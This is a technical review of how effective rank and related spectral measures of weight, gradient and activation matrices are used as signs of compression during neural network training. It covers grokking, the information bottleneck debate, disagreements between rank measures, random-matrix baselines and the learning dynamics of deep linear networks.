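# Effective rank and the spectra of weight and gradient matrices as signs of compression during training

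## Weights, gradients, activations and the idea of compression

The effective rank of a matrix estimates how many directions the matrix uses to a meaningful degree. Researchers compute it for the matrices inside a neural network at many points during training and plot it as a curve. The curve often rises and then falls, or has a knee, where its slope changes abruptly. Researchers commonly interpret this turning point or knee as a change in the network's internal representation from diffuse to compressed. Some also take it as a sign that the network has found a general rule behind its examples. How much the curve can show depends on which matrix it describes and what "compressed" means.

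### Three matrices in one layer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies an input vector x (a list of numbers) by a matrix W of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry of the product. The output vector is h = σ(Wx). If x has three entries and h has two, W has two rows and three columns. Two choices of σ matter below. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1.

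Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Each weight has a slope, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. The gradient is the matrix that holds each slope in the same position as its weight in W.

The output vectors h are the layer's activations. If 1,000 inputs pass through a layer with 128 outputs, stacking the output vectors with one row per input gives an activation matrix of 1,000 rows and 128 columns. Unlike W, this matrix depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

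The weight rank is the effective rank of W, and the gradient rank is the effective rank of the gradient. For activations, researchers usually take the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the activations vary in each direction, and its effective rank is the representation rank. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three because nonlinear functions can make them differ. In a network without such functions, low-rank weights force the gradients and activations to have low rank too. With a nonlinear function such as tanh, this need not hold. For example, if a weight matrix sends every input onto a single line, its outputs span only one dimension, but tanh can then bend the line into a curve that spans many.

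### Singular values and exact rank

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), stretching it by a factor of 3, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two directions are perpendicular, and every other input is a combination of them, so the factors 3 and 1 fully describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs. These factors are called its singular values. For a matrix of any shape, the singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular input directions, a matching set of perpendicular output directions, and a non-negative stretch factor for each pair. The input and output directions usually differ, although they coincide in this example. The matrix's spectrum is the full list of its singular values in descending order.

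The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) doubles the vector (1, 1) and sends (1, −1) to zero, so its singular values are 2 and 0 and its rank is one. If the bottom right entry changes from 1 to 1.01, the singular values become roughly 2.005 and 0.005, and the rank rises to two even though the larger singular value is about 400 times the smaller.

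The weight matrices of trained networks nearly always have full rank. Training starts from random weights, and Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, note that matrices short of full rank have measure zero, so a random draw has no chance of producing one. They count only singular values above a threshold instead. Training then rarely makes any singular value exactly zero. A theorem in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that the weight matrix of a network's first layer tends to low rank as training continues forever, but real runs stop, which leaves the matrix only approximately low rank. The remaining directions are not always negligible. In the small networks of *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), capturing 99% of the change that training made to a weight matrix, measured by squared size, took 77 to 80% of the matrix's full dimension.

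Effective rank comes from signal processing, where the same difficulty arose independently of machine learning. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) addresses problems in which an engineer adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank. Exact rank changes only in whole steps, so a gradual search can't use it to measure progress. The usual workaround was to push one chosen singular value towards zero, but this was sensitive to noise and required knowing the right rank in advance. Effective rank instead uses the entropy of the whole spectrum. It can take any value from one up to the exact rank, which it reaches only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. It is about 1.75 for the matrix with stretches 3 and 1, and about 1.02 for the one with stretches 2.005 and 0.005.

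### Training, memorization and grokking

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the network processes a batch of examples, a program computes the gradient, and every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight slightly. Balzano and colleagues write the combined rule for one weight matrix as

W(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) W(t) − η G(t)

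where G is the gradient, η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a weight on which the gradient does not act loses a thousandth of its size per step and halves in about 700 steps. Decay by itself multiplies all the singular values by the same factor, so it leaves the effective rank where it was. The spectrum concentrates only if the gradient keeps rebuilding some directions while the others fade.

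A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular training step. Researchers can compute the weight spectrum directly from this copy, but to get gradients and activations they must run data through the saved network. Curves of effective rank usually connect measurements made at checkpoints, so the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can tell when a curve bends sharply.

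A network that answers its training examples correctly may have memorized them, in which case it does no better than chance on new ones. It generalizes if it also does well on examples that the researchers held back. Accuracy on the two sets usually rises more or less together. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described a case in which accuracy on the held-back examples rose much later, a delayed generalization known as grokking. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97, with each number given as an arbitrary symbol. Half of the table served as training data. The network was almost perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing until 100,000, and needed close to a million to become as accurate on the other half.

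That run had no weight decay, which the researchers left out to show how late generalization can begin. On another table, weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other training methods tested. The networks never generalized on some tables, including x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where they only memorized even when trained on 95% of the table. Grokking is milder outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with images, film reviews and molecules, using a slightly non-standard set-up. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers. Grokking is useful for studying spectra because the long gap between fitting the data and generalizing from it makes it possible to tell which of the two a change in rank accompanies.

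### What "compression" can mean

Researchers in this area use "compression" to mean at least three properties. A matrix may have a concentrated spectrum, with a few singular values much larger than the rest. A layer's activations may fill fewer dimensions. Or the function that the network computes may have a shorter description. Division modulo 97 illustrates the third property. Its table has 9,312 entries, so a network that has memorized half of it stores the equivalent of 4,656 separate answers, while the rule that generates the whole table fits on one line.

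None of these guarantees the others. The identity matrix just copies its input, so it is very easy to describe, but its singular values all equal 1, which is the most diffuse spectrum possible. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank one, formed by multiplying two random lists of 1,000 numbers, has the most concentrated spectrum possible, but describing it takes about 2,000 arbitrary numbers. Activations can also be close to low rank when the weights are not, because the inputs are. *Lillama* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, relies partly on the finding that the activations of pretrained transformers are closer to low rank than their weights.

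The inference under examination is that when the effective rank of the weights or gradients falls, the activations must be filling fewer dimensions, so the network must have found a simpler function, which is more likely to generalize. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) come close to making this whole argument. They connect low-rank weights with generalization across several kinds of network and suggest that the connection "might intuitively be through Occam's Razor", the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. Their best evidence is that networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized, end up with higher-rank weights than networks trained on the true labels. This shows an association but leaves open whether lower rank contributes to generalization. Patel and Shwartz Ziv start from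 the representations instead, and argue that when these lose rank, the network also discards information about its inputs. They show this connection analytically only for Gaussian data and rely on experiments for the rest.

### Where the idea came from

One source of the compression idea is the theory of low-rank bias, which holds that ordinary training favours low-rank solutions even without an explicit requirement for low rank. Most of its proofs concern deep linear networks, which are chains of matrices with no nonlinear functions between them, and Balzano and colleagues say that a full extension to nonlinear networks does not yet exist. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to practical networks in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*. They conjecture that the bias exists because functions producing embeddings of low effective rank take up more of the space of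 possible functions as depth increases, and they report that on natural data these are often the solutions that generalize well. In *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues traced a bias towards low-rank weight matrices to the combination of small training batches and weight decay.

Such a bias does not necessarily favor the better solution. In a simplified model with 16 classes, *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) found that the effective rank of the output matrix fell from 15 with the shallowest network to about 4 with very deep ones. In related experiments, the networks often settled on a low-rank solution even though a higher-rank one separated the classes by a clearly larger margin. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) described the bias using a notion of rank for the function that a deep network computes.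 This notion is closer to compression in the sense of a shorter description, and it can't be measured from a single weight matrix.

The idea of compression also comes from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), who claimed in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks first fit their data and then compress it. They measured this with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They trained small tanh networks on 4,096 possible inputs, each a string of 12 binary digits. Identifying an input therefore takes 12 bits, and a layer that only separates the inputs into two equal groups retains one bit. For a few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the correct label. Over thousands more, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that once the error is small, noise from the random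 choice of training batches dominates the updates, and the weights drift in a way that removes irrelevant detail. They believed this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, although in their own runs with only 5% of the data it also destroyed information about the label.

Compression in this sense differs from a fall in effective rank, because an invertible transformation leaves mutual information unchanged but can change effective rank. For example, shrinking all but one of a layer's coordinates by a factor of a million reduces the effective rank of its representation almost to one, but the layer still distinguishes every input it did before.

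Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and reproduced the two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared. They explained the difference using a model with a single hidden neuron. The experimenter sorts the neuron's continuous activation into bins so that the measured information is finite. As the weight grows, tanh brings nearly every activation close to −1 or 1, so the values fall into the two end bins and the measured information drops to about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so the measured information keeps rising. The bins are not part of the network, and without them or some added noise the information is generally infinite.

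The same experiments contradicted the rest of the proposal. Networks compressed just as much when trained on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness. Linear networks generalized without compressing, and tanh networks given 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted. The results did support one part of the intuition. When 70 of 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task, the network lost information about those 70, but it did so while fitting the relevant ones, not in a separate phase afterwards.

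Later results are mixed. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a review that judged compression more likely to be absent than present, and a study that found it consistently only in the output layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also lists positive cases, including ReLU networks on tasks that contain irrelevant information. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) revisited the proposal at a much larger scale, following the OLMo2 language models through their public checkpoints and estimating mutual information from the directions of their activations. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters went through both phases, and the 7-billion model switched from fitting to compression roughly when the loss began to level off. The 1-billion model completed the fitting phase, then oscillated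 and moved slowly away from the theoretical optimum.

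## Measures of effective rank and where they disagree

Measures of effective rank summarize a spectrum in one number, and they differ in how much they count the small singular values. The exact rank counts every nonzero value equally. The stable rank, at the other extreme, compares the whole spectrum with its largest value, so small values hardly affect it. Researchers use several measures in between, sometimes under the same name, and the choice of measure can determine whether the effective rank appears to rise or fall during training.

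### One family of effective numbers

Take a matrix with ten singular values, one equal to 10 and nine equal to 1. Its exact rank is 10. To find its effective rank, divide each singular value by their sum, 19. This gives ten shares that add up to one: 0.526 for the large value and 0.053 for each small one. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p ln p = 0.338 + 9 × 0.155 = 1.733

where p stands for a share and Σ adds over all ten. The effective rank is e^H, or 5.66. Taking the exponential turns the entropy back into a count: ten equal shares have an entropy of ln 10, and the exponential of that is 10.

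Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest where one species dominates. Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, carry over the ecologists' solution, a family of "effective numbers" with an adjustable order s:

N(s) = (Σ p^s)^(1/(1−s))

At s = 0, N(s) counts the nonzero shares, which gives the exact rank. As s approaches 1, it tends to e^H, the effective rank. At s = 2, it is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, and as s grows without limit, it tends to one divided by the largest share. Small shares matter less at higher orders, so N(s) never increases with s. If all the nonzero singular values are equal, N(s) equals the exact rank for every s.

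The same formula can be applied to shares of the squared singular values. In the example, the squares add to 109, so the large value has a share of 0.917 and each small one has a share of 0.009. Most measures in use are computed from one of these two sets of shares. In the table, p is a singular value's share of the sum, q is its square's share of the sum of squares, and σ₁ is the largest singular value.

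| Measure | Formula | Shares of | Order | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of σ above 0 | either | 0 | 10 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p) | σ | 1 | 5.66 |
| Squared nuclear-to-Frobenius ratio | (Σσ)² / Σσ² | σ | 2 | 3.31 |
| Entropy rank on squared values | exp(−Σ q ln q) | σ² | 1 | 1.59 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | σ² | 2 | 1.19 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² | σ² | infinite | 1.09 |

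The third row is named after two measures of a matrix's size. The nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The values in the last column would be in descending order for any spectrum. Within each set of shares, the order holds because N(s) never increases with s. From the third row to the fourth, it holds because ln Σσ^t is a convex function of t. In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) give a related chain of inequalities that places the ratio Σσ/σ₁, which is 1.9 here, between the stable rank and the effective rank.

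Both 5.66 and 1.09 correctly describe the same matrix. They differ mostly because the nine small values make up 47% of the sum of the singular values but only 8% of the sum of their squares.

### Cutoffs and tail exponents

Threshold rank, which counts the singular values above a fixed cutoff, falls outside this family. Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, use a cutoff of 0.1 to compare memory-saving methods of training language models. Unlike every measure in the table, threshold rank depends on the scale of the matrix. At a cutoff of 0.1, the ten-value example has a threshold rank of 10. If weight decay shrinks the whole matrix to a twentieth of its size, the singular values become 0.5 and 0.05, and the threshold rank drops to 1 although the shape of the spectrum has not changed. In the paper's 350-million-parameter models, the largest singular value stayed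 around 3 with the GaLore method and peaked at about 40 with Fira. The cutoff was therefore about one thirtieth of the largest singular value with GaLore, and about one four-hundredth of the peak with Fira.

Energy rank avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of top directions whose squared singular values add up to a chosen fraction of the total. The result depends heavily on that fraction. In the ten-value example, one direction reaches 90%, but it takes five to reach 95% and nine to reach 99%. Thibeault and colleagues use 90%, while Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, use 99% for networks trained on modular arithmetic.

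Thibeault and colleagues also list measures that derive the cutoff from the spectrum. One sets the cutoff at a multiple of the median singular value, chosen so that pure noise should fall below it. Another puts it at the elbow of the sorted spectrum, the point farthest from a straight line between the largest and smallest values.

A tail exponent describes the slope of the spectrum instead of counting directions. Let λ be the square of a singular value, and suppose that above some cutoff λ₀ the density of these squares falls in proportion to λ^(−α). The usual estimate of the exponent from n values above the cutoff is

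α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ/λ₀)

A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large values. Under an exact power law, the i-th largest singular value is proportional to i^(−1/(2(α−1))), so the singular values fall as i^(−1/2) when α is 2 and as i^(−1/4) when α is 3. A lower α therefore means a more concentrated spectrum above the cutoff, but it does not describe the values below it. The formula also returns a number when the values don't follow a power law. With a cutoff of 1, it gives 3.17 for the ten-value example, which has one outlier, nine identical values and no tail.

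### Two checkpoints, two opposite trends

The measures in the table need not move together, even though they always come in the same order. Suppose that by a later checkpoint the second singular value in the example has grown from 1 to 5, while the eight after it have halved to 0.5. This could happen if the network had learned a second useful direction while weight decay shrank the rest. The singular values still add up to 19, and the largest is still 10.

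The effective rank falls from 5.66 to 4.28, and the squared nuclear-to-Frobenius ratio falls from 3.31 to 2.84. All three measures that use squared values rise: the entropy rank from 1.59 to 1.83, the participation ratio from 1.19 to 1.52, and the stable rank from 1.09 to 1.27. A researcher plotting effective rank would report compression, while one plotting stable rank would report that the matrix had become more diffuse. The measures disagree because eight small singular values shrink while one grows. In the effective rank, the shrinking outweighs the growth, but the eight small values contribute almost nothing once they are squared.

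The difference can be much larger in a matrix of realistic size. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of independent random numbers with variance 1/1,000 has singular values spread almost continuously from 0 to 2, a range that random-matrix theory calls the bulk. According to the limiting result that Thibeault and colleagues quote, adding a single learned direction of strength s produces an outlier at s + 1/s if s is above 1; otherwise the direction stays hidden in the bulk. With a strength of 3, the outlier appears at 3.33, and the stable rank drops from about 250 to about 91, while the effective rank stays close to 805. With a strength of 0.9, none of the measures in the table moves noticeably. A flat curve of effective rank is therefore weak evidence that a matrix contains no learned directions, because a few of them hardly change the sum over a thousand values.

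In a small network with one hidden layer, Mehendale and Chopra found that the stable rank of the first weight matrix peaked at around step 12,600, while the effective rank stayed near its maximum until about step 19,000. They continued three of these runs from step 20,000 to step 100,000, and over that period the effective rank fell by 9%, from 115.1 to 104.8. The stable rank, calculated by dividing the squared norms they report by the squares of the largest singular values, fell by nearly 40%, from about 43 to about 26.

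### What a random matrix scores

The random weights at the start of training have unequal singular values. Mehendale and Chopra fill that network's first weight matrix, which has 128 rows and 194 columns, with independent draws from a normal distribution. Its effective rank before training is 114.6 out of a possible 128, as random-matrix theory predicts. The singular values of such a matrix lie roughly between √194 − √128 and √194 + √128, or from 2.6 to 25.2, and this spread alone lowers the effective rank by about 13.

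The baseline depends on shape, because the singular values of a long, thin random matrix are closer to equal than those of a square one. For a large m by n random matrix, the participation ratio is about mn/(m + n) and the stable rank is about mn/(√m + √n)². The effective rank has no simple formula, but it can be found by numerical integration over the limiting distribution. The next table shows all three as fractions of the smaller dimension.

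| Shape of the random matrix | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 128 by 194 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| One side three times the other | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One side four times the other | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

During training, the effective rank of the 128 by 194 matrix fell from 114.6 to about 104. An untrained 128 by 128 matrix would have an effective rank of about 103. Without knowing the matrix's shape, a reader therefore can't tell whether an effective rank of 104 out of 128 means that the matrix has been partly compressed or that it has never been trained.

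Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply this baseline to a wiring diagram of the fruit fly's central brain. The diagram's participation ratio is 0.18 times the number of neurons, compared with the 0.5 times expected of a square random matrix. They conclude that the wiring is much more concentrated than independent random connections would be.

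The baseline also depends on the weight initialization. Some networks start with matrices whose singular values are all equal, so every measure in the family begins at its maximum. The safest baseline is the network's own checkpoint at step zero or, if that is unavailable, a new matrix generated by the same initialization code.

Subtracting the baseline from a later measurement does not give the effective rank of what the network has learned. Thépaut and Verzelen studied a closely related problem, estimating the effective rank of an unknown matrix from a single copy with random noise added to every entry. Norms that use even powers of the singular values, such as the Frobenius norm, can be estimated with an error that does not depend on the hidden matrix's rank. For the nuclear norm, the best possible error is larger by a factor of the matrix's smaller dimension, up to a logarithm. They therefore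 argue that the participation ratio and its higher-order versions are easier to recover from noisy data than the entropy-based effective rank, which divides by the nuclear norm. The analogy with trained weights is imperfect, since training also changes the noise. But if much of the initialization survives, the same difficulty is likely to arise, because effective rank then mostly describes the bulk.

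### One name, several quantities

Roy and Vetterli's definition uses shares of the unsquared singular values. Mehendale and Chopra follow it, as do Shivagunde and colleagues. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, uses "effective rank" for the entropy rank on squared values and points out the difference. For the ten-value example, Roy and Vetterli's definition gives 5.66 and Truong's gives 1.59, so readers can't compare levels between these papers. They can still compare trends if a result holds under more than one measure. Truong checked this and found the same kind of decline after generalization in the participation ratio and the stable rank.

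The same ambiguity affects activations. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are, up to a constant factor, the squared singular values of the activation matrix after subtracting each column's mean. The representation rank therefore applies the entropy formula to squared singular values, whereas RankMe, a popular measure of representations, applies it to the singular values directly.

The formula that Yunis and colleagues print also omits the exponential. They define "EffRank" as the entropy H and divide it by the rank R to get a normalized value. Yunis (2026), *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that incorporates the earlier paper, prints both formulas unchanged. Within a single layer, omitting the exponential hardly affects the direction of a curve, because the entropy and its exponential rise and fall together, but it makes changes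 look smaller. For example, when effective rank falls by half, from 100 to 50, entropy falls by only 15%, from 4.61 to 3.91.

The normalization causes a more serious problem for comparisons between layers. Its stated purpose is to compare values "across layers and time", but a perfectly flat spectrum scores ln(R)/R, which depends on R. A flat spectrum scores 0.065 at rank 64 and 0.012 at rank 512, although both are as diffuse as possible. The thesis shows the normalized values as a color map with one row per matrix. For VGG, an image classifier, the map has block-like patterns, which Yunis attributes to the layers' different channel dimensions. If the plotted values follow the printed formula, the normalization would produce such blocks even if every layer were equally diffuse. Dividing H by ln R or e^H by R would avoid this, although neither would remove the effect of matrix shape on the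 random baseline.

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) keep the exponential. They study Pythia, a suite of language models with public checkpoints, and divide the effective rank by a dimension H to compare models of different sizes. They define H as the width of the intermediate representation inside an attention or MLP block (an MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately). In Pythia's MLP blocks this width is 4D, where D is the width of the stream that connects the layers. A D by 4D matrix has at most D nonzero singular values, so its effective rank divided by H cannot exceed 0.25. Yet they count a layer's value as large when it reaches 0.95, and they describe the MLP values as large throughout training in every model but the smallest. They probably divided by D, or by the smaller of the two dimensions.

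If that reading is right, an MLP layer could pass the 0.95 threshold without learning anything, because a random D by 4D matrix already scores 0.97 on this scale. The attention output matrix is square if all its heads are kept together, and a random square matrix would score only 0.81, below the threshold.

Clark and colleagues use "effective rank" for another quantity. They build connection matrices by adding random components of chosen strengths, and their effective rank r describes the number of dominant components relative to the number of neurons. The participation ratio of the squared singular values, as a share of the dimension, is r/(1 + 2r), so a participation ratio of 0.18 corresponds to an r of about 0.28. For a matrix of independent random entries the participation ratio is 0.5, which the formula reaches only when r is infinite. Because r has no upper limit, it is not a rank in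 Roy and Vetterli's sense, which cannot exceed the dimension of the matrix.

### Measuring the spectrum of a weight matrix

To measure effective rank, a researcher first chooses which matrices to include. Yunis measures each query, key, value and MLP matrix separately and leaves out biases and normalization parameters, which are vectors and have no useful spectrum. Convolutional layers store their weights in a four-dimensional array, so the researcher has to flatten it into a matrix. The spectrum depends on how the array is flattened, which is usually into one row per output channel.

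Measuring an attention layer also requires deciding how to group its weights. The layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices, which software may store as one large block. Mehendale and Chopra stack the heads of their small transformer, which has a width of 128 and four heads of width 32. With random weights, the stacked 128 by 128 query matrix would have an effective rank of about 103, or 81% of the maximum. Splitting it into four 32 by 128 matrices would give about 31 per head, or 97%, and fusing queries, keys and values into one 384 by 128 matrix would give about 122, or 95%. Because the weights are random, none of these differences reflects learning. The grouping should suit the question, for example separate heads to find out whether one has collapsed, and it must stay the same for all the checkpoints on a curve.

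Researchers can also measure the change in the weights since initialization, W(t) − W(0), to remove the random starting point. This works without weight decay, although the change is zero at the first checkpoint and has no effective rank there. With strong weight decay, subtracting W(0) can add the random matrix instead of removing it. In the transformer of Mehendale and Chopra, decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at every step, so by step 4,000 only 2% of the initial matrix is left. The change since initialization then contains the other 98% with its sign reversed, and its spectrum may look random even if the learned part has very low rank. Subtracting only what remains of the initial matrix, (1 − ηλ)^t W(0), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, avoids this. Shivagunde and colleagues also measure the difference between consecutive checkpoints. This describes recent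 movement in the weights, so it depends on the spacing of the checkpoints and can't replace the rank of the weights themselves.

Each value should then be divided by the random baseline for its matrix's shape before averaging over layers. Otherwise the average partly reflects how many square and elongated matrices the network has. The result also depends on the kind of average. For two layers of equal width with effective ranks of 100 and 4, the ordinary mean is 52, but averaging their entropies and then taking the exponential gives 20. It is better to publish the values for individual layers as well, because an average can hide layers that move in opposite directions. In the gradient measurements of Diehl Martinez and colleagues, one averaged curve seemed to contradict the overall trend, and they could explain it only by looking at each layer.

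Mehendale and Chopra also recommend reporting the training step with every count, since the count may still be changing long after accuracy has levelled off. They further recommend measuring, under the same conditions, a network that has not generalized, because effective rank changes in those networks too.

Numerical precision matters most for measures that give weight to small singular values. Many checkpoints store each number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a rounding error of up to about 0.4%. Across a large matrix, these errors act like a small random matrix added to the weights. For example, rounding a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of exact rank one, formed from two random lists, creates almost a thousand tiny singular values. These raise its effective rank from 1 to roughly 1.5, while its stable rank remains 1.00 to two decimal places. Converting the file to a more precise format afterwards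 does not undo the rounding, so a curve that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit checkpoints can contain a step caused by rounding rather than training.

The singular value decomposition should run directly on W, in at least 32-bit arithmetic. A common shortcut takes the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ instead. Those eigenvalues are the squared singular values, so the ratio between the largest and the smallest is squared too, and in 32-bit arithmetic the shortcut loses singular values below a few ten-thousandths of the largest. This makes almost no difference to the stable rank or the participation ratio, but it can noticeably distort the effective rank of a matrix with a long tail of small singular values.

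## How training reshapes the spectrum of a weight matrix

Weight decay alone cannot concentrate a spectrum, so the gradient must strengthen some directions more than others. This is easiest to study in a deep linear network, because under suitable conditions each singular value follows its own equation.

### Why large singular values pull away

A network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear function between them multiplies its input by the product W = ABᵀ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the training data determine one best product, whose singular values are the targets for those of W. When the layers are also aligned, each direction trains independently of the others. Aligned means that the output directions of the first layer are the input directions of the second, and the outer directions of the pair match those of the best product.

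If the first layer stretches a direction by b and the second by a, the product stretches it by σ = ab. With s as the target for that direction, gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − σ) and db/dt = a(s − σ)

where t is training time in units that absorb the learning rate. If the layers are also balanced, meaning that a and b both equal √σ, then

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

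A small singular value therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, and slows only as it nears its target. This proportionality arises because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights. If the second layer barely passes on a direction, changing the first layer in that direction hardly affects the loss, so the first layer's gradient there is small.

The equation has an exact solution, σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st)), where σ₀ is the starting value. The table applies it to a product whose singular values all start at 0.001 and have targets of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

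| Time | Target 4 | Target 3 | Target 2 | Target 1 | Effective rank of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.80 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.95 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.98 | 0.29 | 3.21 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 3.58 |

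At time 1, the largest singular value is almost five times the second, although their targets differ by only a third. The effective rank is at its lowest, but the loss has fallen by only 43%, so the most compressed checkpoint in this example is an early and rather poor one. Most of the learning happens later, while the effective rank rises again towards 3.60, the effective rank of the best product.

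Depth causes the effect. A single matrix trained on the same task obeys dσ/dt = s − σ, so the growth rate of each singular value depends only on its remaining error. Starting from zero, all four singular values would reach the same fraction of their targets at the same time, and the effective rank would be 3.60 throughout.

With L balanced layers, each layer stretches the direction by σ^(1/L), and the same derivation gives

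dσ/dt = L σ^(2−2/L) (s − σ)

With two layers the exponent is 1, so two small singular values with the same target keep the same ratio as they grow. With four layers it is 1.5, and the larger singular value grows proportionally faster. For example, if two singular values in the four-layer case start at 0.01 and 0.02 and share a target far above both, the smaller has reached only about 0.04 when the larger reaches 0.25, so their ratio has grown from 2 to about 6.

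Balzano and colleagues credit the closed-form solution to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014), who studied a special initialization in which the singular vectors stay fixed. They credit Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) with extending the analysis to more general starting points. The extension still requires balanced layers, and Yunis points out that there is no reason to expect the usual random initializations to produce them.

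These equations describe the product, but researchers usually measure one layer at a time. In a balanced two-layer network, each layer's singular values are the square roots of the product's, so they are proportionally closer together. At time 1 in the example, the effective rank is 1.80 for the product but 2.79 for each layer. Measuring a single layer can therefore make the whole network's computation look less concentrated than it is.

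If the target has low rank, most of a layer's singular values may not be involved in learning. Balzano and colleagues present a theorem for linear networks whose d by d layers start as scaled orthogonal matrices, so that all of a layer's singular values start out equal. When the target has rank r, at most 2r singular values in each layer separate from the rest. The other d − 2r remain equal to one another, and their directions never change. This happens because the first gradient is a multiple of the weight matrix plus a matrix of rank r. The rank-r matrix affects at most r input directions and r output directions, and gradient descent only rescales everything else. In their example, with three 30 by 30 layers and a target of rank 3, six singular values evolve.

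The loss alone barely shrinks the remaining singular values. In a three-layer network with a starting scale of 0.1, each step reduces them by a fraction of 0.0001 times the learning rate. So without weight decay, a network can fit a low-rank target perfectly while its weight matrices still have a high effective rank.

### Directions learned one after another

In the table, the four singular values reach half their targets at times 1.04, 1.33, 1.90 and 3.45. A smaller starting value delays all of them and lengthens the gaps between them. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues proved that a class of nonlinear networks also learns in similar stages. While all the weights are tiny, the gradient signal is almost constant, so each weight grows exponentially at its own rate. The fastest one reaches a noticeable size first, and the loss drops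 quickly as that weight begins to affect the network's output. The loss then stays nearly flat until the next weight reaches a noticeable size.

When the starting weights have size α, the length of each stage is proportional to log(1/α), and the number of non-negligible products of weights increases by at most one per stage. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the length of the plateaus, but the drops between them take about as long as before.

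The proof needs strong assumptions. The network must depend on its trained weights only through products of pairs, with one weight from each of two lists. A transformer qualifies if its attention matrices are diagonal and its other layers are not trained. The rank of the attention matrices is then the number of non-negligible products. The network must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU. Training must follow the gradient in infinitely small steps, from a starting scale that tends to zero. No two weights may emerge at exactly the same moment. Each plateau must lie near a strict local minimum for the weights already in use, and small disturbances must not change where the next stage ends. The result doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, because the weights may then keep growing instead of settling.

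Boix-Adserà and colleagues then ran experiments without most of these restrictions. They trained vision transformers on the labelled-image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They trained all layers with full matrices, using cross-entropy and Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. In each attention head they tracked two products, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and output matrices. The stable rank of the change in these products since initialization rose gradually and ended low compared with the stable rank of the initial matrices. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 model it stayed below 10.

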